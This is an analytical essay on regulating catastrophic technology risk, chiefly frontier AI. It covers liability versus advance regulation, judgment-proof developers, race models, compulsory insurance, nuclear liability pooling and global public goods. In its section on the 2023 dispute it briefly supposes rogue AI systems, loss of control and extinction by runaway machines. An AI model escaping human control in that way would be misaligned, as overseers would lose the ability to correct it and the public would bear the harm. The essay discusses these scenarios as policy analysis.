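# How Far Government Regulation of Catastrophic Technology Risks Should Reach

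## What counts as a catastrophic shared risk, and what is in dispute

A catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or injury, or of damage on a national scale. Governments have long made special rules for technologies that carry such a risk. Nuclear plants need licences, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens work under biosafety controls. Legislators in the United States and Europe are now arguing over whether the most capable AI models need special rules too, and what else those rules should cover.

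Someone could use a general-purpose AI model to help design and grow a pathogen that then spreads. An employer could use the same model to sort job applications, and it could rank women below men with the same record. The first case is hypothetical, but the second has a close precedent in Amazon's hiring algorithm. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) use that example in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explaining that companies had mostly hired men, so a model trained on past hiring favoured men. In a law review article, Kolt (2024) similarly pairs biased lending algorithms with catastrophes on the scale of COVID-19, and argues that policymakers have a responsibility for both.

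The pathogen is a *tail risk*, an unlikely outcome at the extreme end of the range of possible losses. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, the same as a harm that kills 1,000 people every year. Regulators can learn which precautions work from the record the steady harm leaves, but the pathogen has about a 90 percent chance of leaving no record over a century.

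It is also a *widely shared risk*, meaning that people across a country or beyond bear it without having chosen it and cannot opt out. A tail risk isn't always widely shared, since a mountaineer runs one by choice, and city smog is a widely shared risk that is common rather than rare. Job applicants rarely get to pick the software that screens them, so lack of choice doesn't cleanly separate the pathogen from the hiring tool. But the pathogen threatens everyone, including people who have never heard of the model.

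Hiring bias belongs with the *broad social harms*, which are frequent, individually smaller or gradual. The usual examples are discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and job loss. Such harms can still be large in total. Brauner and Chan (2023) recount in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Job loss does not fit the category neatly. Tokson and colleagues think AI may displace "huge proportions of the workforce", which would do damage on a national scale, but gradually and without any single disaster.

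Both cases involve an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produced it. The developer and its customer agree on terms, but the people who later fall ill or don't get an interview were not part of that agreement. An externality can therefore justify government action, but it can't explain why a law should cover the pathogen and leave out the hiring tool.

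The two cases differ more clearly in who benefits from prevention. A safeguard that stops a pandemic protects everyone, whether or not they paid for it. This makes it a *public good*, which private actors undersupply. A fairer hiring filter mainly helps the applicants who pass through it, and an employer who wants the best candidates has some reason to pay for one.

The law has two basic tools. Under *liability*, the injured person sues after the harm, and a court makes the responsible party pay. *Advance regulation* imposes duties before harm, such as testing a model or reporting on its dangers. A rejected job applicant can in principle sue and recover lost wages, but nobody can compensate the dead after a pandemic, which is the simplest reason for advance regulation.

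The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts responses along similar lines. It recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for those that build up slowly. It calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. But its definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than the one above. It groups catastrophic with existential risks and describes consequences that could threaten humanity's long-term survival. A pathogen that killed 100,000 people would be a catastrophe under any ordinary legal definition but might not be under this one. Each law sets its own figure, so two people who both favour "regulating catastrophic risk" may have different events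 in mind.

### Three questions that people run together

1. Should government act on catastrophic risks at all, or leave them to firms, insurers and courts?
2. If government should act, is this a job for national government or for states and localities?
3. Should special rules for frontier technology stop at catastrophic risk, or should they also cover broad social harms?

"Special rules" means duties that apply to a company because it develops frontier technology. In AI, these duties would fall on a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, as defined by computing power, revenue or spending. Discrimination law already applies to employers whatever software they use, and it would still apply under even the narrowest frontier law. The third question is whether the model's developer should have its own duties concerning bias, fraud or privacy.

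People often treat arguments about the first two questions as arguments about the third. A pandemic crosses state lines, and no firm could pay for the damage. That is a good reason for a national duty to guard against pandemics, but it has no bearing on whether the same statute should also require a bias test. The case for a narrow law needs a further premise, perhaps that other laws handle bias well enough, or that an agency with both jobs would do the important one badly. Those premises may be true, but they need their own evidence. Similarly, proof that hiring tools discriminate today shows that somebody should deal with the problem, but not that a frontier AI statute is the right place to do it.

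The answer to the first question can also depend on the harm. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* (2023) treats bias, privacy and the exploitation of workers as policy problems, and says government is the most important actor in addressing them and already has the tools. For loss of control over very powerful systems, it predicts that private safety research and careful development will reduce the risk most, while government funds research and imposes controls. These priorities are nearly the reverse of those in a narrow frontier law.

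### Four positions

Under a *narrow scope*, the special rules cover only catastrophic risks. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, comes close to this view. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, summarises the tension in Ball's position as a strong case against broad advance regulation of AI, alongside risks in areas like cyber operations and biosecurity that are hard to dismiss. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, warned of immediate dangers to national security. Their proposals included mandatory safety audits for frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Ball Buchanan Bipartisan AI Security May 2026* (2026). Ball has a stake in the outcome because he is going to build a frontier policy team at OpenAI, as he announced on The Cognitive Revolution's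 *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Under a *broad scope*, the same rules also cover broad social harms. Tokson and two other law professors want oversight at every major stage of a model's life, from design and training to deployment and later fine-tuning, and they think most of it would address both catastrophic risks and social harms. Their best example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal toxic output and how much dangerous information the model contains.

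Others would write separate laws for each kind of harm. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the national government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But the failed bill he sponsored in Utah in 2026 covered both child safety and public safety. It would have required large developers to produce a public safety plan and, if they ran popular chatbots that minors could reach, a child protection plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

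The last position is *no special regulation*. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, as wanting government to enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. Stout's position is similar. He accepts that AI is risky and wants clear, enforceable rules against specific kinds of misuse, but no general oversight of AI systems. He is open to identity checks on customers who seek access to the most sensitive capabilities, which would be a kind of special regulation.

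The first and third positions are closer than they look. Someone who wants separate laws can support a national statute confined to catastrophe, provided that other legislatures pass laws on the remaining risks and the national statute leaves them free to do so. Otherwise, separate laws amount to narrow scope in practice, and the remaining risks are left uncovered.

### The 2023 dispute

The dispute over which harms deserve attention predates all of the current statutes. In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, circulated a petition to pause the most advanced AI work. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's social effects, published a letter urging people to look at the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies, as Just Security reported.

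In May, a one-sentence statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and called for making its reduction "a global priority". More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did executives of AI companies.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They also distrusted the industry leaders who were proposing rules against future rogue systems, because they thought those rules would entrench the leaders' own power. They argued that any harm a rogue AI might do was far more likely to come first from a "rogue human" with AI's help.

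That last argument fits badly with how people now remember the dispute. A person who builds a pathogen with a model's help is a rogue human and also the standard example of catastrophic risk. So part of the 2023 objection was specifically about extinction by runaway machines, and it mostly doesn't apply to a law against AI-assisted bioweapons. Lazar and colleagues did not want to drop extreme risks from the conversation. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and be well placed to deal with new ones.

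An editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public arena handles extreme risks, criticizes that line.

Brauner and Chan, who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, answered in August that the two kinds of harm share root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Another is that competition pushes companies to release systems without enough checks. They pointed to a health care algorithm that was supposed to allocate care by need but estimated need from past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. On this view, that failure and a future loss of control are the same problem at different scales, and independent audits of AI companies would help with both. Worry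 about extinction does not commit anyone to a narrow law, since Brauner and Chan were worried enough to sign the statement and their remedies look a lot like broad scope.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes, step by step, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Critics say, for instance, that such talk inflates hype and investment. For that to count as distraction, the hype has to exist, the talk has to have caused it, and it has to pull effort away from current harms. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT could have caused the investment boom by itself, and the boom could then have led to the worry about extinction.

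Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed some people headlines about AI as an existential threat, others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group no headlines. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Participants still rated immediate harms higher than extinction on both AI's capability to cause them and their likelihood. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical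 significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with more participants, found no such drop.

This is decent evidence against distraction among ordinary readers. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures, where committee time, agency budgets and expert staff are scarce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Distraction at that level is what matters for the scope of a statute, and an online survey using five headlines can't test for it.

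### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and two of the three panelists Keith covered on December 1 doubted that Congress would pass one within a year. Federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far come mainly from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which covers the most capable models, is still a House bill, and one of its two authors was reworking it in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). States have gone further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act as essentially a federal version of the two. Colorado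 passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter one based on notices. The European Union covers both kinds of harm in a single AI Act, which classes hiring software as high-risk and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk.

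## Testing whether private firms would prevent the harm

All these laws impose duties before anything has gone wrong. Such duties are worth having only if firms, insurers and courts would otherwise leave too much risk in place. A developer whose model contributed to thousands of deaths would face lawsuits, lose customers and probably go out of business, so it already has a strong reason to be careful, though that reason may not be as strong as the danger warrants.

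### Shavell's four questions

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out a test for choosing between liability and advance regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under his test, the choice depends on whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

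Firms usually know more than regulators about their own products, which favours liability over regulation. A firm that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it, whereas a regulator has to choose the method and may choose badly. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit even careful firms. But a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes, or that nobody will sue, takes too little care, so regulation has the advantage in those cases.

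This test gives mixed results for an AI catastrophe. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, and Friedman (2025) adds in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that rules go out of date quickly. His example is an audit requirement for models above a fixed size, which would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. But even developers have no past AI-assisted pandemics to learn from.

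The main weakness of liability is that a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. A developer worth $800 billion could in principle cover the hurricane damage, but only a twentieth of the pandemic's cost.

A lawsuit could also fail against a developer with plenty of money. If a terrorist group released a pathogen that it had designed with a model's help, the victims would have to trace the outbreak to the group, find out which model it had used, and persuade a court to blame the developer as well as the terrorists.

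Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that liability and regulation often work best together. Regulation alone fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator knows too little, and liability alone fails because some firms escape suit or can't pay damages.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the full damages it could cause. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a firm too little. Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because he loses everything either way.

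In the model, a firm spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. An accident does damage *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the average damage. Under *strict liability*, the firm pays whenever it causes harm, but it can never pay more than its assets, *y*. If it cares only about average gains and losses, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. When *y* is smaller than *L*, each extra dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care, or nothing if it has very few assets.

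The firm may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Building the plant might have been wrong even if the utility ran it well.

### An $800 billion firm and a $5 trillion disaster

In a passage quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), former White House adviser Dean Ball imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that a company has "little incentive" to avoid such a disaster if prevention costs it real money now.

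Suppose a firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost society $5 trillion, and a precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance. If average losses are the right measure, the precaution is worth $2.5 billion a year to society, because it removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $5 trillion. But the firm can lose at most $800 billion, so the same reduction is worth at most $0.4 billion a year to the firm, and it doesn't buy the precaution.

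This assumes that a court would certainly hold the firm liable, that the firm cares only about average outcomes, and that the $2 billion buys one year of protection. The table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Yearly value to society | Yearly value to the firm | Who gains from spending $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion | Society only |
| The firm is worth $4 trillion | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Society; the firm breaks even |
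| Courts hold the firm liable half the time | $2.5 billion | $0.2 billion | Society only |
| The disaster costs $500 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion | Neither |
| The yearly risk is 1 in 2,000 | $1.25 billion | $0.2 billion | Neither |
| The yearly risk is 1 in 100 | $25 billion | $4 billion | Both |

The judgment-proof problem changes the firm's decision only if the yearly risk is between 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 200. Below that range, the precaution costs more than it saves, so the firm is right to refuse it. Above it, the firm would pay for the precaution out of self-interest. Nobody can say with confidence whether a particular model's risk falls within the range.

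The firm would buy any equally effective precaution that cost less than $0.4 billion. So heavy spending on safety shows that a developer buys the cheap precautions, but not that it buys all the ones worth having. A one-off payment of $2 billion for ten years of protection would also be attractive, since the firm would gain $4 billion over the decade before discounting. Such lasting protection is less likely in an industry that replaces its models every few months.

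A *negligence* rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required, can help a little. If courts treated the precaution as required care, a firm that took it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. The firm would avoid all of its average yearly penalty rather than half. This would double its incentive to $0.8 billion, still far short of $2 billion. Courts would also have to know what proper care for a frontier model looks like.

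Baker does a similar calculation with a 1-in-10,000 risk. He caps the firm's loss at $400 billion because claims of that size would already bankrupt it. The cap looks too low, since by his own account the bankrupt company's owners would be left with nothing and so would lose all $800 billion. His refinement, that the first dollars spent on safety probably do the most good, is more useful. In his model, the company spends $13.3 million where society would want $35.2 million, a smaller shortfall than the gap in incentives suggests. But the expected damage left over is more than ten times as high as it would be if the company spent the full $35.2 million.

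### What competition adds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the precaution also delays the firm's next model, and the delay reduces its chance of winning a $500 billion market by one percentage point. That adds an expected loss of $5 billion, so the precaution now costs the firm $7 billion. Even a firm rich enough to pay the full $5 trillion would refuse, because the precaution would save it only $2.5 billion in expected damages.

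But if a rival serves the market about as well, that extra $5 billion goes to the rival and isn't lost to society, so the precaution is still worth buying. **Making the firm pay for all the damage it causes doesn't solve this problem.** A rule that delays every competitor equally can solve it, because no firm falls behind.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

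In the model, firms race to achieve AGI even when its expected value is negative, which happens once the market exceeds a critical size. In a smaller market, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI even after allowing for the risk. Dziuda explained why firms race anyway to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

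Adding ordinary competitors therefore doesn't make this race safer, but existing competitors' responses to each other can. If one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the danger when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but increases the danger when the number of firms is above the critical size. So a limit on computing power could make a small market more dangerous.

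Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one firm's restraint. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all the labs together, its rivals slow only part of the way toward that pace. The model's three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research spending.

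Gan also separates two reasons for a lab to hurry. It wants to beat its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Liability deals with the second reason. But in his model, removing the gain from arriving first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap if that chance is 25 percent. These shares fall to 65 and 44 percent if he averages over the order in which he removes the two motives. All of these shares are products of Gan's assumptions, not measurements. He set the strength of the contest between labs to make them race at a speed he had already assumed, so the contest had to account for whatever the other motives couldn't.

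His common rule counts only the labs' own interests and ignores everyone else's losses, so even selfish labs would want such a rule if it also bound their rivals. Bueno de Mesquita interprets some executives' calls for regulation this way. Lazar and colleagues suspect that such rules would entrench the industry's leaders. They could be right too, since a law that kept the number of developers small would slow the race in these models and also protect the companies already in it.

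Other models differ on how firms respond to greater danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)*, two evenly matched firms both pause when their capabilities are only a little beyond what safety work can handle, but race when they are far beyond it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, firms deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions when the possible catastrophe is larger. All four models are theoretical. They make it plausible that firms would race against their own interests, but they can't show how likely that is.

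### Reputation and the cost of capital

Customers punish dangerous products most effectively when the customers are also the victims. An airline with a bad safety record loses passengers. But the people who would die in an AI-assisted pandemic may never have bought anything from the developer, so they would have no business to take elsewhere. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws the same distinction and finds that markets discipline firms more weakly when an accident harms outsiders.

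Reputation adds nothing to the firm's potential loss in the worked example, because its $800 billion value already includes its customers' trust. Reputation matters more for smaller failures that the firm would survive. A disaster at one lab could also turn the public against the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power, and each lab would prefer that the others pay to prevent such a disaster.

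Investors can charge a reckless firm more for capital. If the firm had also borrowed $200 billion, its creditors could lose that sum, and the precaution would be worth $0.5 billion to shareholders and creditors together. A pension fund with shares throughout the economy has a stronger reason to care, since a $5 trillion disaster would damage everything it owns. This incentive is real but probably not one to rely on, because the fund would have to understand the developer's safety work and get other shareholders to act with it.

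### Insurance that firms have to buy

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily, so the law would have to compel it. If the man with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would go towards losses he could never have paid himself.

In the worked example, a fair premium for $5 trillion of cover would be $5 billion a year. The precaution would reduce it to $2.5 billion. The firm would spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $2.5 billion in premiums, which is what society wants.

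However, the insurer has to be able to see the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and the firm's own money is no longer at risk. Shavell shows that a fully insured firm then takes no care, which is usually worse than having no insurance. He notes that insurers might easily check a nuclear plant's safety equipment but find it hard to tell how well the utility trains its operators. Precautions in frontier AI seem closer to operator training, because an insurer can confirm that a developer tested for dangerous capabilities, but it is much harder to know whether the test would have found them.

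It's also unclear who would sell a $5 trillion insurance policy. A law could instead require developers to hold enough assets to cover the harm, but in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) Shavell warns that such requirements can keep out firms whose activities are worthwhile. A $5 trillion minimum would exclude the $800 billion developer no matter how careful it was.

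Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but says it did not fund his research, thinks insurance could still make frontier AI safer. Insurers can price each firm's risk separately, audit firms, refuse cover, or fund safety research. They can also do harm by underpricing risks to win business, or by helping clients comply only on paper and hide information. He would therefore require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the developers. He would forbid developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout doubts that such an insurer would emerge without a legal mandate.

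### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

The nuclear industry already combines compulsory insurance with a shared fund. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to compensate members of the public harmed in a nuclear accident. The act also capped each operator's liability to encourage private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

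Compensation comes in layers, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025) gives current figures:

1. The operator carries $500 million of private insurance for each plant site.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country pays up to $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors in the pool, this adds $15 billion and brings the total to $15.5 billion.
3. A surcharge of up to 5 percent can raise the contribution to $165.9 million per reactor.
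4. If money still runs out, Congress has to consider whether to provide more relief.

One of the 95 reactors is San Onofre Unit 1, which no longer operates but is still in the pool, according to the NRC. The commission elsewhere puts the fund at more than $16 billion, probably because that figure includes the surcharge.

The limit was about $660 million when Dubin and Rothwell (1987) examined the Act's safety incentives in *Preparing for the Improbable*. It is now $15.5 billion, which is only an eighth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Critics call the limit a subsidy because operators don't pay for the risk above it.

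It is hard to establish whether the insurers made plants safer. An insurer with $500 million at stake has a reason to inspect a plant, but no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. The shared layer gives an operator little extra reason to improve its own plant, because the maximum contribution per reactor is the same for careful and careless operators.

The Price-Anderson Act gives nuclear plant operators a reason to watch each other, because its shared layer of coverage makes them all help pay for a serious accident at any one plant. Congress added that layer in 1975, but operators didn't set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to monitor each other until 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. This suggests that the accident influenced them more than the prospect of paying for someone else's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects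 every plant, so the industry's safety record can't show that insurance would work without a regulator. Price-Anderson is better evidence that a government can arrange a fund for victims.

### Sharing liability among AI developers

Friedman proposes a shared layer of liability for frontier AI, modelled on the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Unlike nuclear operators, they would pay in proportion to their riskiness, which a formula would estimate from things like computing power and AI revenue.

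If six developers were each worth $800 billion, the one that might cause the $5 trillion disaster could still lose only $800 billion, so its incentive would barely change. But the other five could lose up to $4 trillion between them. Halving the chance of the disaster would be worth $2 billion a year to them, enough to pay for the whole precaution. They would have good reason to audit their rival, share safety tools with it, or refuse to insure it until it improved.

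Friedman recognises that firms may take more risks if others will pay. His most straightforward solution is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own assets first. But he worries about bankrupting a firm close to an important safety breakthrough, so he also considers having the others pay before that point.

The harder problem is the small number of frontier developers. Splitting $5 trillion among six of them would come to about $833 billion each, more than any of them is worth, compared with about $53 billion each among 95 contributors. Their share prices would probably also collapse after an AI catastrophe, just when the money was due. Shared liability would help most with disasters that are too big for one firm but well within the means of the whole industry.

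Courts could also extend liability to whoever controls the developer, as Shavell suggests for parties that have assets of their own and can influence what the firm does. If an $800 billion developer belonged to a group worth $4 trillion and a court could reach the parent's assets, the group would break even on the precaution. Extending liability in this way would not change the incentives of an independent lab.

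### Punishing near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes collecting some of the missing money before a disaster, through punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for but that could easily have been much larger. A contained attack of this sort is a *precursor incident*, an event that falls short of catastrophe but shows how one could happen.

The $800 billion firm would avoid paying $4.2 trillion of the disaster's cost, or $4.2 billion a year on average. Suppose it also has a near miss once every 50 years, twenty times as often as the disaster, and the precaution halves both risks. A penalty of $210 billion for each near miss, which the firm could pay, would also average $4.2 billion a year and make up the whole difference. The precaution would then be worth $2.5 billion a year to the firm, the same as to society.

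If near misses were only twice as common as disasters, the penalty would have to be $2.1 trillion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. With these numbers, the proposal works fully only if near misses are more than five times as common as disasters. A catastrophe might also come without warning, and large penalties give firms a reason to hide near misses. American constitutional law limits how far punitive damages can exceed actual harm, so a court might not be able to impose a $210 billion penalty for an attack that did little damage.

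### What better liability law can and can't repair

Some of these failures have legal remedies. If victims can't prove which model an attacker used, a legislature can require developers to keep records. It can replace negligence with strict liability when courts don't know what proper care requires, or make developers report near misses so that people can sue over them. Insurance and shared liability can strengthen deterrence when damages would exceed what one firm could pay. Criminal penalties can deter executives who would risk the company but not prison, although Shavell notes that they are costly to impose. With these reforms, liability could probably handle many harms on the scale of Hurricane Katrina.

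Liability can't cover a disaster that causes more damage than the whole industry can pay for, and it can't remove the disadvantage of falling behind a rival. Both problems call for advance regulation that binds every competitor.

The regulator would still know less than the firms, which is a reason to require testing and outside audits before prescribing specific methods. But audits may not be enough if the main problem is that firms are racing each other. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan predicts that it won't slow the race. In his 75 percent scenario, requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent, while coordinating the pace of development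 lowers it to 4.1 percent. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but they show how a safety rule could work as intended and still leave most of the danger in place.

Liability is useful even when regulation is well designed. Shavell points out that a firm that obeys every safety rule doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may still build things that aren't worth the danger.

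## Deciding whether the task belongs to national government

Firms take too little care when they can't pay for a disaster or when preventing one would put them behind a rival. A state legislature, a national government, an international body or a private auditor could set the rules that should make them take more. The choice depends partly on how many countries have to cooperate before anyone is safe.

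### How many countries it takes

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by the effort they require. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, he illustrates the *single best effort* with a massive asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years. He is confident that somebody would pay to deflect it, because a single country would gain more from its own survival than the whole project would cost.

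Eradicating smallpox depended on the *weakest link*, the country that did least. The disease was killing over a million people a year when the campaign began. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated his contacts, smallpox would still be circulating. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today.

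Limiting climate change takes a *combined effort* because the outcome depends on total emissions. Each country gains from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett adds *mutual restraint*, in which states agree on what they ought not to do.

| Type | What success depends on | Example | Can one country supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One successful project | Deflecting an asteroid | Yes, if it has the technology |
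| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating smallpox | No |
| Combined effort | The total of all contributions | Limiting climate change | Only in part |
| Mutual restraint | States holding back | Not building biological weapons | Only for its own conduct |

Frontier AI falls into more than one category. Developing a vaccine against an AI-designed virus is a single-best-effort problem, because one country could do it and share the vaccine with everyone. Preventing AI models from helping to design the virus is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. Slowing an AI race between countries requires mutual restraint.

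A national law can be very effective against misuse while only one country's firms can build the dangerous models, but much less effective once others can build them too. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months. If that estimate is right, a national law would mostly delay misuse, which is useful if somebody uses the time to prepare vaccines or repair vulnerable software.

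Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, consider whether a few powerful states might supply AI safety by themselves. Such states could gain enough from safety standards to enforce them even if nobody else contributed, and other countries would benefit too. But if each powerful state acts alone, it may provoke the others to race. A country that is well placed to test its own companies' models can still struggle to slow the competition those companies are in.

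### Searching for asteroids

Asteroid detection is the clearest case of one country protecting everyone. In 1998, NASA took on a goal from Congress to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometre wide, which could threaten civilisation, within ten years. It eventually reached the goal, and has now found 874 of these asteroids, or about 95 percent, with an estimated 50 left to find.

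In 2005, Congress set a much larger goal in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, giving NASA 15 years to find 90 percent of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that 44 percent had been found after 20 years. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the figure at about 40 percent in February 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

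The share was 24 percent in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. If it kept growing at the same average rate, the search would reach 90 percent in about 2050.

Part of the problem is technical, because many of these asteroids are dark and ground telescopes see only a limited part of the sky. Amy Mainzer, who leads NASA's project to build a better telescope, told a House subcommittee that the existing ones weren't sensitive enough, according to Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*. The new telescope, NEO Surveyor, will look for the asteroids' heat from a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a planned launch date of September 2027.

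The rest of the problem is a lack of money, which forced NASA to replan the telescope. The replan raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the projected launch from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). If the telescope launches in 2027 and completes the search within the expected 10 to 12 years, it will finish between 2037 and 2039, almost two decades after the deadline.

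The telescope costs about $5 per American. Congress couldn't easily fund even that on time, although the United States would benefit even if no other country paid. A review of Barrett's book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, explains that countries tend to undersupply even single best efforts because leaders would rather have another capable country pay. Barrett's example also makes the politics look easier than they are, because everyone in it already knows that the asteroid is coming, whereas a search has to be funded before anyone knows whether there is something to find.

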